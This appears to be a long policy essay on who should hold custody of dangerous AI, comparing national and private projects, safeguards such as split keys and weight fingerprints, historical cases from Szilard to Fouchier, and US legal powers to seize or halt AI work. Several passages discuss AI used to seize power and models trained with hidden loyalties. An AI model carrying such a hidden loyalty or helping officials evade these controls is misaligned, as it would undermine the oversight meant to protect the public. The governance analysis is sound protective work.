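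A chief executive could try something similar, but he would start without an army and would have to hide his preparations from the government. A head of state starts with legal authority over the armed forces and can classify information that would expose him. But legislators and judges are supposed to watch him, so the danger depends heavily on whether they can see what the AI does and stop it.

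In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier use the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives in a narrow corridor between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. AI could make a state too strong or too weak. Most governments leave many small offences unpunished because they lack the staff to pursue them. With cheap AI labour, officials could prosecute every minor tax error their opponents made. But if private groups have strong AI and the state has none, the state may be unable to enforce any law against them, so keeping AI away from the government altogether is not safe either.

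### One project or several

A government could take over several companies and keep them separate, but proposals for a national project usually involve merging them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the two arrangements.

The best argument for merging AI projects is protection against theft. Thieves need only one copy of the weights, so several projects are no more secure than the weakest. If five companies have similar models and thieves have an independent 10% chance of robbing each, the chance of at least one theft is 41%. A single project would be safer as long as its own risk was below 41%, and it could also use the government's best protection.

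However, a single project would be a more valuable target, and might attract determined attacks before its defences were ready. It could also employ as many people as the separate companies did, any of whom might be a spy. Governments also lose dangerous files. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and a month later other people used one in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. A government can also demand strong security from companies without merging them. It has a better case for taking model weights from a hobbyist, whose home network would be unlikely to stop a professional thief.

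The government would depend on the project's existing engineers to keep the AI safe. AISI has shown that officials can test advanced models well, but training a model to behave safely is a different skill. If the engineers resigned in protest, the government would have the weights without the people who understood them best. A merger would end the commercial race that tempts companies to neglect safety, but it would also remove rivals with the skill and motive to expose one another's mistakes.

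*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), by Adam Thierer, argues more broadly that under state control, officials would choose which firms and designs to support, and firms would put their effort into pleasing politicians. Thierer cites as an example the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airline routes and prices. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter brought in to reform the board, found it so attached to the existing airlines that he decided the government should abolish it.

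Thierer is probably right that state control would slow innovation. That is a serious drawback for ordinary products, but a weak objection when the purpose is to slow down a dangerous system. His evidence of political interference is more worrying. The Trump administration used its special rights over U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. The chairman of the agency that licenses broadcasters also threatened their licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war. An official with similar power over an AI company could press it to change the answers millions of people get from its models. The chairman could threaten broadcasters without the government owning them, so the same objection applies to licensing AI. Any licensing law should therefore limit officials to questions of safety and let companies appeal to a court.

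It is hard to predict how merging American AI projects under the government would affect rivalry with China. Pooling American chips could increase the American lead, and a country with a large lead can slow down when the dangers are greatest. But China might merge its own projects in response and try harder to steal the weights. American leaders who had justified the merger as a way to win the race would also struggle to explain a pause. Thierer thinks government direction would weaken the United States' position by undermining private investment and competition.

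Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power, but the group stresses its uncertainty. The answer depends on which disaster seems most likely. Somebody who worries mainly about dictatorship should prefer several projects, though one well-guarded project could reasonably be preferred if the main worry is terrorists stealing a model.

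### Can safeguards make a single project safe?

If a government does create a single project, Forethought's report on coups recommends these safeguards:

- The government should prefer a partnership with companies to full ownership, and let several organisations sell access to the models.
- Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries should oversee the project.
- Written rules should require the AI to obey the law and forbid officials to use it for personal or party advantage.
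- No single official should be able to make the main decisions alone.
- The project should share its strongest abilities with several independent bodies, including its auditors and the legislature.

Forethought also recommends technical checks. Different teams should handle different stages of training, and outside auditors should see the code and data, where signs of a hidden loyalty are easier to find. The project can compute a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, a short code that changes if anybody alters them. If several institutions keep the fingerprint, each can check that it is using the original model. But the fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that somebody planted during training.

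Forethought suggests that the army buy AI from several suppliers, and that it divide command of autonomous weapons among many officers or require several people to approve an order. A single national project makes it difficult to buy from several suppliers, because there may be only one left.

The obvious objection is that a leader who wants power will remove the safeguards. In its paper on a single project, Forethought asks what would stop such a project from ignoring them once it was powerful enough. In its report on coups, it answers that many leaders might seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, that a leader would need help to remove some of the safeguards, and that other powerful people could resist the removal of the rest. This answer is reasonable for opportunistic leaders, but it is much weaker for a determined leader with a loyal legislature.

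Some safeguards are harder to ignore because the system does not work without them. An agency could encrypt its copy of the weights and split the key into five parts, any three of which would open it. If the president, the legislature, a court, the company and an allied government each held one part, the president would need two of the others to agree before unlocking the weights. A committee that only receives reports, by contrast, can only complain afterwards. The protection is weaker once the key holders unlock the model to run it, because whoever controls the machines might then copy the weights.

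### Which democracy, and whom does it represent?

About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If the American government had custody of an AI system that endangered everyone, it would be deciding for the other 96% without their votes. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, so an American election would not be enough to authorize those decisions.

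The principle is hard to apply literally. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that we can't tell whom a decision will affect until we know what the decision is, so the principle would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. A more workable version would give people a say in proportion to what they stand to lose. This version still supports giving foreigners a say over the AI project, since a catastrophe could kill them as easily as Americans. It also counts against private control.

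Forethought's paper on world government favors a coalition of democracies over a vote of the whole world. It argues that going from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from a large coalition to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only about ten. In a 24-country survey it cites, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern their country. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

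The multiplication is a reasonable guide to the danger of dictatorship, but a poor guide to fairness. The step that looks smaller would bring in more than 7 billion people, who have as much to lose as anyone else. Forethought partly addresses this by proposing that countries outside the coalition get large benefits and credible promises that it will respect their sovereignty. Those promises might also make these countries less likely to steal the weights or attack the project. But their people would still have to trust a body they could not vote out.

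A democracy may also lose the features that made it trustworthy. The case for government custody depends on voters being able to dismiss their leaders, courts being able to overrule them and journalists being able to find out what they are doing. AI could weaken these checks further. For example, if the state earned most of its income from AI companies, it would depend less on taxpayers and have less reason to listen to them. Elections may also be too infrequent. Forethought suggests that advanced AI might do a year's thinking in a day, in which case each copy would do over 1,400 years of thinking between two presidential elections.

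When the checks on a government are weakening, a builder has more reason to refuse to hand over an AI system, but hardly any more reason to keep running it. He can stop it or delete it without giving officials anything. Inspectors might copy the model's weights, so he should ask them to test it remotely.

Giving the system to a healthier democracy abroad would often be illegal and could start the rivalry that the builder hoped to avoid. A hobbyist could at least carry the model's weights across a border, but a company would have to leave its data centre behind. A foreign democracy is more useful as a joint overseer, because it can object without having sole control.

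### Other custodians

Altman would prefer an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks what countries do with nuclear material. According to Inc. Russia, it would audit AI systems and track the use of computing power and electricity. It would not need to hold any model weights, so its officials could hardly use them to seize power. But it would depend on the cooperation of China and other countries building advanced models, and its monitoring would not detect a hobbyist using sixteen chips.

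The joint laboratory would resemble CERN, the European centre for particle physics, and supply models to its member countries. If one member became authoritarian, the others could resist, at least if they had their own copies of the models or shared control of the machines. Forethought proposes a temporary arrangement that the members would renegotiate after some years, as the members of Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, did. Each country's votes would reflect its size but stay fixed, so that nobody could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. The main difficulty is persuading the leading country to share its lead.

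Haydn Belfield has proposed a partnership led by the United States, in which allied governments and companies would carry out the largest training runs together. This would keep the companies' engineers at work and let several governments observe the project. It would probably be easier to arrange than a global laboratory. But the United States would still dominate the partnership, and the participating companies could use the government's protection to shut out competitors, so it would need most of the safeguards for a national project.

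Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) suggests letting people anywhere buy shares in the companies that build AGI, while the host government regulates them. The plan relies on familiar laws and could begin at once. It would give many foreigners a share of the profits, but votes would go to those with money, leaving the poorest with none. Outsiders might also get little control. If Anthropic's planned share sale raises $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion, for example, the buyers will own only about 5% of the company.

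Governments could also take a veto instead of a copy of the AI. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions proposals for golden shares, which would let a government block decisions that threaten public safety. It compares AI with the hydroelectric dam at Muscle Shoals, which Henry Ford tried to lease in 1921. Congress refused, and the public Tennessee Valley Authority later took charge of the region's power. A veto suits dangerous AI better than public operation does, because the public wanted the dam's electricity but may just want a dangerous model to stay switched off.

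A company could instead surrender its project to a rival. OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. One possible trigger was "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Such a promise could end a dangerous race without any new law. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival qualified, and if it kept the promise, even more power would pass to a private company. In October 2026 Altman reportedly told his staff that OpenAI must not give ground to its competitors.

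### What each builder should hand over

If a company holds the AI, the safest arrangement is usually to leave the weights where they are, station inspectors on site and give a public authority the power to order a halt. The company keeps its engineers, its rivals can keep scrutinising it, and the government does not acquire a system that its leaders could misuse. If the company cannot keep thieves out, the government has a good reason to move the weights somewhere safer, but it should let several institutions control access. It should also have independent auditors check the model for hidden loyalties before any agency uses it.

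A hobbyist can't provide that kind of security for long. If his system is dangerous and nobody needs it, he should delete the weights, perhaps while an official watches. If experts need to study it to prepare defences, he could give an agency an encrypted copy, with the key split among several holders. A secret method is harder to protect, because anyone who learns it can use it again, so he should reveal it only if the defences depend on it.

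## What happened when earlier scientists gave dangerous work to the state, or refused?

In 1936 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, gave the British government his secret method for a nuclear chain reaction. He later had almost no say over the atomic bomb that grew out of the idea. Since then, other researchers have quit state projects, fought orders to keep quiet, or published before anyone could stop them. Many of their choices were similar to those AI developers may face, though their work was very different.

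### Szilard's patent

Szilard fled to England after Hitler came to power in 1933. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy biography, describes an idea he had that September while crossing a London street. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, each of those could set off another atom, and the reaction would grow until it gave off an enormous amount of energy. He applied for a British patent in 1934. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, he offered the patent to the government free of charge so that secrecy law would cover it. The War Office declined in October 1935, but the Admiralty accepted in February 1936.

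The historian Alex Wellerstein, who writes the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, argues that the patent Szilard gave the Admiralty described neither a bomb nor really a reactor. Szilard didn't know which element would release extra neutrons, and one of his main examples relied on pairs of neutrons stuck together, which nobody had observed. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable at the time to dismiss the patent as too speculative.

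By December 1938 Szilard had given up too. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls asking the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. A few weeks later he learned that uranium atoms split when they absorb a neutron, and he telegraphed to cancel the request. The War Office had judged the document fairly and still missed one of the most dangerous ideas of the century. An agency may turn away a hobbyist who brings it an unproven method for building AI, for equally good reasons.

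Szilard next tried to persuade physicists to keep quiet voluntarily, so that Germany would not learn that a chain reaction might be possible. Enrico Fermi, who was also working at Columbia University, put the chance at about 10%, which he called remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". In March 1939 experiments at Columbia confirmed that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard's and Fermi's teams sent papers to a journal but asked it to delay publication. Fermi wanted to publish but accepted the majority's view.

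The agreement collapsed almost at once. Szilard had written to Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris in February asking for secrecy, but the team published the same discovery in *Nature*. Fermi then saw no point in holding back, and the head of Columbia's physics department decided to publish everything, partly because Rabi believed the results had already leaked to Illinois. In fact, Szilard had told one physicist there, who had promised to keep the secret. One team's decision to publish was enough to defeat the plan, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

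Szilard and his friends also struggled to interest the American government. A Navy committee listened to Fermi and did nothing. In July a Navy adviser replied that there was almost no way to fund the research. Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt dated 2 August, but it did not reach him until October.

Once the government took an interest, Szilard lost control of the matter. TheArticle's *How the Allies got the bomb first* reports that officials excluded foreign-born scientists from the early committees on security grounds. From 1942 he was chief physicist at the Chicago laboratory that built the first reactor, according to the Nuclear Museum, but he had little influence over how his work was used. In July 1945 about 70 scientists signed his petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms and a chance to surrender. The petition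 did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

The patent stayed secret until 1949. Perrin (1949), an official in the British atomic energy division, told Szilard that it would be legally invalid and so was of no interest to the government. Szilard had surrendered the idea to keep it from others. Secrecy did keep his patent from other physicists, but they reached the chain reaction without it.

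Szilard's case is an imperfect guide for an AI builder because his idea for a chain reaction was useless without uranium and years of engineering, and the government needed him during those years. A trained model works as soon as an agency loads the weights onto suitable chips, so the government would need its builder for less time. A builder who wants conditions should get them agreed before the handover.

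### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its own bomb, Rotblat asked to go home to Britain.

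The head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken one security rule by meeting an acquaintance in Santa Fe, but he could show that many of the recorded conversations were invented. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story about Rotblat's wife, who was still in Poland, and Rotblat obeyed. A box with all his research notes and letters disappeared from the train to New York, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

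Holdren's obituary of Joseph Rotblat, *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Rotblat thought most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how their work would be used. Some of those with doubts wanted to see whether the physics worked, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat spent the rest of his working life in medical physics and campaigned against nuclear weapons. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for his campaigning.

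His departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which the project tested about seven months later. The ban on explaining why he left may have mattered more than the loss of one physicist, because it kept colleagues with similar doubts from learning that someone had acted on them. An engineer whose company is about to come under government direction should ask whether he would be free to explain a resignation.

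But Rotblat worked on a government project from the start, so he could withhold only his own labour. The staff of a private AI company can refuse together before the government has the model weights. They may lose that bargaining power as AI does more of the research, because the models would keep working after the staff left.

### Secrecy orders on ciphers

In the 1970s American universities began publishing research on ciphers, a subject that had belonged mostly to the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied, through an affiliated foundation, for a patent on an encryption device invented by one of its professors, George Davida. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. He could be fined $10,000 and imprisoned for two years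 if he disclosed it, as Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. The office did not tell him the reason for the order, how long it would last, or how he could appeal.

The foundation's patent counsel later attached a copy of the order to a letter to a colleague (Bremer, 1978, *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*). The order required the university to warn anyone who already knew a significant part of the invention. If that person was a foreign national or in a foreign country, the university instead had to report them to the Patent Office without mentioning the order to them. Bremer explained that the foundation could have formally challenged the order but hadn't. The university administration apparently got the order lifted, in June 1978, by talking to the people who had asked for it.

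Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle had a similar experience with a cheap voice scrambler. According to an internal history quoted in *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021), two NSA directorates opposed secrecy, and one official pointed out that the underlying technique was already public. But the operations directorate wanted a secrecy order and got it. The inventors took their story to the journal *Science*, and a senator asked for a hearing on their behalf. Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that the NSA never asked the inventors for their side, but decided that October that the danger was less severe than it had thought.

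Both orders ended because the inventors had connections or publicity. No court had ever examined whether a secrecy order was justified, according to the House Committee on Government Operations report *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The report counted between 4,100 and 5,100 orders in force at any time over the previous 20 years. Hardly any became news. The famous cases are therefore a biased sample, because a secrecy order that works leaves no public dispute for historians to write about. Governments may have kept inventions quiet more often than Davida's story suggests.

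### The voluntary review

After these disputes, universities and the NSA looked for an arrangement both could accept. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a nine-member group that included mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer. The group considered but rejected compulsory review of all cryptography papers, partly because its members, who had no security clearances, felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed.

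Instead, the group proposed that authors send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would return them promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Even then, the author could still publish. Davida, the only dissenter, doubted that anyone could separate basic research from its applications and feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

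By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and in both cases everyone was satisfied with the outcome. Wallerstein gives reasons why this success might not carry over to other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together and who published fewer than 100 papers a year in total. The NSA also understood the subject thoroughly. Even so, it worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through and do serious damage.

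AI doesn't fit these conditions well. Thousands of people publish AI research, and releasing one model's weights could matter more than all their papers. A good cipher in public hands made the NSA's eavesdropping harder, but it also protected banks and businesses from fraud, so secrecy weakened security too. Unlike a cipher, an AI that breaks into networks can carry out attacks itself, though it can also help defenders find weaknesses.

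The government had some leverage over researchers even without a secrecy order, because it paid for much of their work. In 1980 a National Science Foundation grant required the cryptographer Leonard Adleman to hold back for up to 60 days any results that might need classifying, so that officials could review them. When Ronald Rivest, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was due a grant, MIT objected to the wording and negotiated a milder version. A government could put similar terms in its contracts with an AI company, but this would give it no leverage over a hobbyist who pays for his own machines.

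### PGP

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email, without asking anyone's permission. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was a felony, as the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* explains. PGP was soon in use all over the world, though Zimmermann said other people had put it on the internet.

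The US Customs Service investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years. He told senators that the case had closed in January 1996 without an indictment, by which time PGP, his encryption program, had become the usual way of encrypting email worldwide (*Zimmermann's Senate testimony*, 1996). The prosecutor gave no reasons for closing the case and warned in the *Wall Street Journal* against concluding that the internet was "now free for export".

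A conviction might have frightened other programmers, but it would not have removed any copies of PGP. The same would be true of an open-weight model. Unlike PGP, though, the largest open models are too big to run on an ordinary home computer.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article by freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check it for accuracy. They replied that parts of it were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused and said it would publish unless a court stopped it.

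The government sued the next day, and in March a federal judge forbade publication. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would damage press freedom but could be corrected later, while one against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that fail and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he wrote that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement". Before issuing the order, he offered to appoint five mediators, two of them weapons scientists, but the parties did not agree.

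In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the order, because two government reports on bomb design had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years by mistake. One revealed all three ideas that the government called the essential secret. Warren ruled that the mistake had not legally put the reports in the public domain, though he could not tell whether foreign agents had read them. The order bound only the magazine and its staff. Newspapers published the information, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

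Warren's argument about unequal risks also applies to AI. It is a good reason for a temporary halt while experts examine a model, but a weaker one for an order that binds only one of many possible publishers. A leaked model could also do more harm than Morland's article did. A country that read the article still needed factories, scientists and nuclear material, but someone who downloads a capable model's weights needs only a computer powerful enough to run them.

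### Bird flu and export licences

In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced at a conference in Malta that his team had made the H5N1 bird-flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, so the altered virus might also have spread between humans. An American advisory board asked his team and another that had done similar work to leave key details out of their papers. The board withdrew its objection in March 2012 after seeing revised versions.

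The dispute had surprised the Dutch government. According to UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, the government saw an export licence as the only tool it had. European rules required one for sending certain sensitive technology abroad. In March the health minister told parliament that the rules covered detailed information about the virus, as CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported. Fouchier at first said he would not apply for a licence because he was convinced he didn't need one. Facing up to six years in prison, he eventually applied under protest. The government granted the licence in April, and the paper came out that summer.

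Erasmus then went to court to establish that scientists need no licence to publish. A district court sided with the government in September 2013. An appeal court annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015, but only because Fouchier had already applied for and received his licence. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that, by the appeal court's reasoning, the lower court should never have taken the case. After more than three years, it was still unclear whether the government's demand had been lawful.

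This is a problem for the advice to obey first and appeal afterwards, because once a builder complies, the courts may decide there is nothing left to rule on. An AI company that accepts an order under protest should therefore ask the government to agree in writing that a court may still rule on it. A hobbyist has no lawyers to negotiate such an agreement, so he might need a law that guarantees him a hearing.

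The licence covered information, while the virus itself was in a laboratory that inspectors could visit. Anyone repeating the experiment from the paper would also have needed a laboratory and considerable skill. Publishing an AI method is similar to publishing Fouchier's paper, but publishing a model's weights is closer to sending the virus to everyone who asks for it.

### A reactor in a garden shed

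David Hahn, a teenager in suburban Detroit, is the closest of these cases to the hobbyist. Ken Silverstein told his story in *The Radioactive Boy Scout*, a 1998 article in Harper's Magazine. Hahn wanted to build a breeder reactor, which makes new nuclear fuel as it runs. He extracted americium from smoke detectors, thorium from camping lantern mantles and radium from old clocks, and he wrote to officials and companies for advice while posing as a physics teacher. He worked mostly in a shed behind his mother's house. He never came close to building a working reactor, but he made the shed dangerously radioactive.

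No agency was looking for Hahn when, in August 1994, police answered a call about a young man who seemed to be stealing tyres. They found him with a car full of odd materials and a locked toolbox that he warned them was radioactive. State officials did not learn about the shed until November. By the time they reached it, his family had thrown much of the material out with the household rubbish because they feared losing the house. In June 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency used its powers over hazardous sites to take the shed apart. Workers sealed the remains in 39 barrels and sent them to a dump in Utah. The job cost about $60,000.

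The clean-up worked because the danger was in objects that workers could find with a radiation meter and take away. Hahn's own Geiger counter had picked up radiation several houses down the street, and this frightened him into starting to dismantle the project before the police stopped him. A computer running a dangerous model gives neighbours no comparable warning, and taking it away may leave copies elsewhere. Hahn was also much less dangerous than he would have been with a working reactor, but the material for one was far beyond his reach, whereas a hobbyist can download a capable model.

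### What governments could control

Governments did better at controlling scarce materials than at controlling information that people could copy. The US government failed to contain either PGP or the hydrogen bomb article. Szilard's colleagues could keep the fission results secret for no more than a few weeks, and he soon turned his attention to uranium. In July 1939 he and the physicist Eugene Wigner wanted to warn Belgium not to sell Germany uranium ore from its mines in the Congo. That plan made sense because a rival could repeat the neutron research on its own but would still need a source of ore. Much later, inspectors could check South Africa's claim to have given up its bombs partly by accounting for its uranium.

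Chips are the closest thing in AI to uranium, but model weights, once released, can be copied freely, like the encryption program PGP. The comparison between chips and uranium also weakens over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a hobbyist needs, while the amount of uranium in a simple bomb depends mainly on physics and has not fallen much since 1945.

The cases also suggest that governments depend on researchers coming forward. Szilard offered the government his patent, Davida's university and Nicolai applied for patents, and *The Progressive* sent its article to the Department of Energy. Fouchier spoke about his work at a public conference. Zimmermann and Hahn told no official what they were doing. Zimmermann had already published by the time anyone investigated, and police found Hahn by luck.

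If a government coerces researchers who cooperate, others may keep quiet. The House Committee on Government Operations complained that private inventors had to choose between publishing without a patent and risking the confiscation of their ideas. The law promised compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945 and had denied ten of them. Few hobbyists would report an AI project on those terms. They would be more likely to report one if an agency promised in advance to pay for what it took and to give its reasons within a fixed time, as the NSA tried to do for researchers who wrote cryptography papers. Such promises matter less for a company, since officials know where it is, but it too will share its test results more freely if doing so does not automatically lead to a secrecy order.

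## Which legal powers could a government use to stop or take an AI project?

Officials hardly need a law to accept a project that its builder volunteers, but they need legal authority to stop or take it if he refuses. No US statute gives them a general power to halt a dangerous AI project or confiscate its weights, so they would have to rely mostly on laws that Congress wrote for arms factories, foreign enemies and atomic bombs.

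### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to keep the armed forces supplied during the Korean War. The president holds its main powers and can delegate them to department heads. Under Title I, he can make a business accept a government contract and fill it before its other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities, which might include computing power. Title III instead authorizes loans, subsidies and purchases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

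Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the Defense Department, which threatened to use the Act on Anthropic in February 2026, could order access to a model from a company that already sells it and insist on being served first. It would have more trouble ordering the company to hand over the model's weights. Commerce Department regulations normally let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. A company that sells access to its model but has never sold the weights could rely on that rule. Commerce can override the refusal, but the company could then ask a court whether the demand still counted as prioritizing orders.

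The Act is even less suited to ordering a project to stop, because its purpose is to get things made. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes an indirect route, in which the government allocates so much computing power to its own project that nobody else can train a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act may allow this but calls its feasibility contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting that market.

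The Act is more useful for finding out what a company is doing. It lets the president demand reports and inspect records and premises when this is needed to administer the Act. President Biden used it in a 2023 order that made companies report plans to train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that even while the order applied, companies did not have to run any particular safety test.

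All these powers legally apply to a hobbyist, but he has no customers whose orders the government could displace, and his sixteen chips would add almost nothing to national defence. Title I also excludes employment contracts, so the government can't use that title to make him or a company's engineers work for it.

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives the previous expiry date as 30 September 2026. In early September Trump signed a stopgap spending law, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the programmes it extended. An August draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), set the new expiry date at 11 December. The stopgap's funding runs out the same day,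 according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The Act was therefore in force in late 2026, but on an extension of only ten weeks. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025.

A longer renewal could narrow Title I. Under H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, the president could use the title only for a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public-health emergency. This limit would be a minor obstacle in an AI crisis, because the president declares national emergencies himself.

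### Export controls and sanctions

The Commerce Department can require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. A rule it issued in January 2025 would have covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

The department can also act against a single company without writing a general rule. It sends an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that certain exports now need a licence because they might, for example, help a foreign army. NVIDIA received one in August 2022 about selling its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. Another, in April 2025, covered its H20 chip and led the company to take a charge of $4.5 billion. These letters take effect at once, and Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the usual law on challenging agencies in court.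 The company can still argue that the department has violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory powers.

The US Commerce Department can act more easily against foreign companies by putting them on its Entity List, which restricts what others may export to them. In November 2026 it added Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, and six other companies in Southeast Asia (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That month the department also issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres.

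Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California can count as exporting it to the engineer's home country, so a licence requirement on weights could badly disrupt a company with many foreign staff. But it would not stop American staff from training the model or American customers from using it. The regulations also generally exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction, so a builder may be able to escape the controls by publishing the model.

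The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president wider powers over foreign dealings. He must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block or forbid transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest, and anyone who wilfully disobeys faces up to 20 years in prison. The president could freeze a foreign investor's stake in an AI company or forbid Americans to do business with Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2.

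An American who trains a model on his own machines with his own money is mostly out of the Act's reach. If he only downloads GLM-5.2, he could point to the Act's exception for information and informational materials, which federal judges relied on in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Whether the exception covers weights is an open question. The president can confiscate property under the Act only if it is foreign, and only during armed hostilities or after an attack. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use the Act to impose tariffs, which suggests that judges will not read his powers under it broadly.

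### Secrecy orders and criminal law

Under the Invention Secrecy Act, the Patent Office orders an invention kept secret when a defence agency concludes that publishing the patent application would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, and the agency can have it renewed. The Act applies to small inventors as well as large companies. Carl Nicolai, for example, received an order for his voice scrambler. But a builder can avoid the Act by never applying for a patent. Even if the builder does apply, the application describes a method and need not contain the model's weights. An order to keep the method secret also doesn't stop the applicant from using it in private.

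The government cannot simply declare a builder's notes secret either. Its ordinary classification system covers only information that it owns, produces or controls, such as the results of a military contract. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel is secret from the moment somebody creates it, even if that person has never seen a government document. The Energy Department administers this rule, and the Justice Department can ask a court to forbid disclosure, as it did with *The Progressive*.

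If a hobbyist's model worked out how to build a hydrogen bomb, the design would be secret at once. The government might argue that the weights were secret too, because the model could reproduce the design on request, but that argument is untested. The rule doesn't cover a model that designs viruses or breaks into banks. Congress could write a similar rule for AI, but researchers might break the law by discussing an ordinary idea whose importance nobody had noticed. It is also uncertain whether the existing rule satisfies the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because the government dropped its case against *The Progressive* before an appeal court ruled.

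Ordinary criminal law is probably the most practical of these powers to use against a hobbyist. If he uses a model to break into a company's network, prosecutors can charge him and ask a court to take the computers he used. On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI (National Law Review, 2026). The task force relies on existing powers, and federal law does not generally make it a crime to train or own a dangerous model, so the police may have to wait for evidence that he has attacked somebody or is planning to.

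### Seizure without a statute

A US president can seize private property only if a statute or the Constitution gives him the power. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* in 1952. In April of that year, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills. He argued that a stoppage would endanger American troops. Eight weeks later, the Court ruled against him by six votes to three because it found that neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized the seizure.

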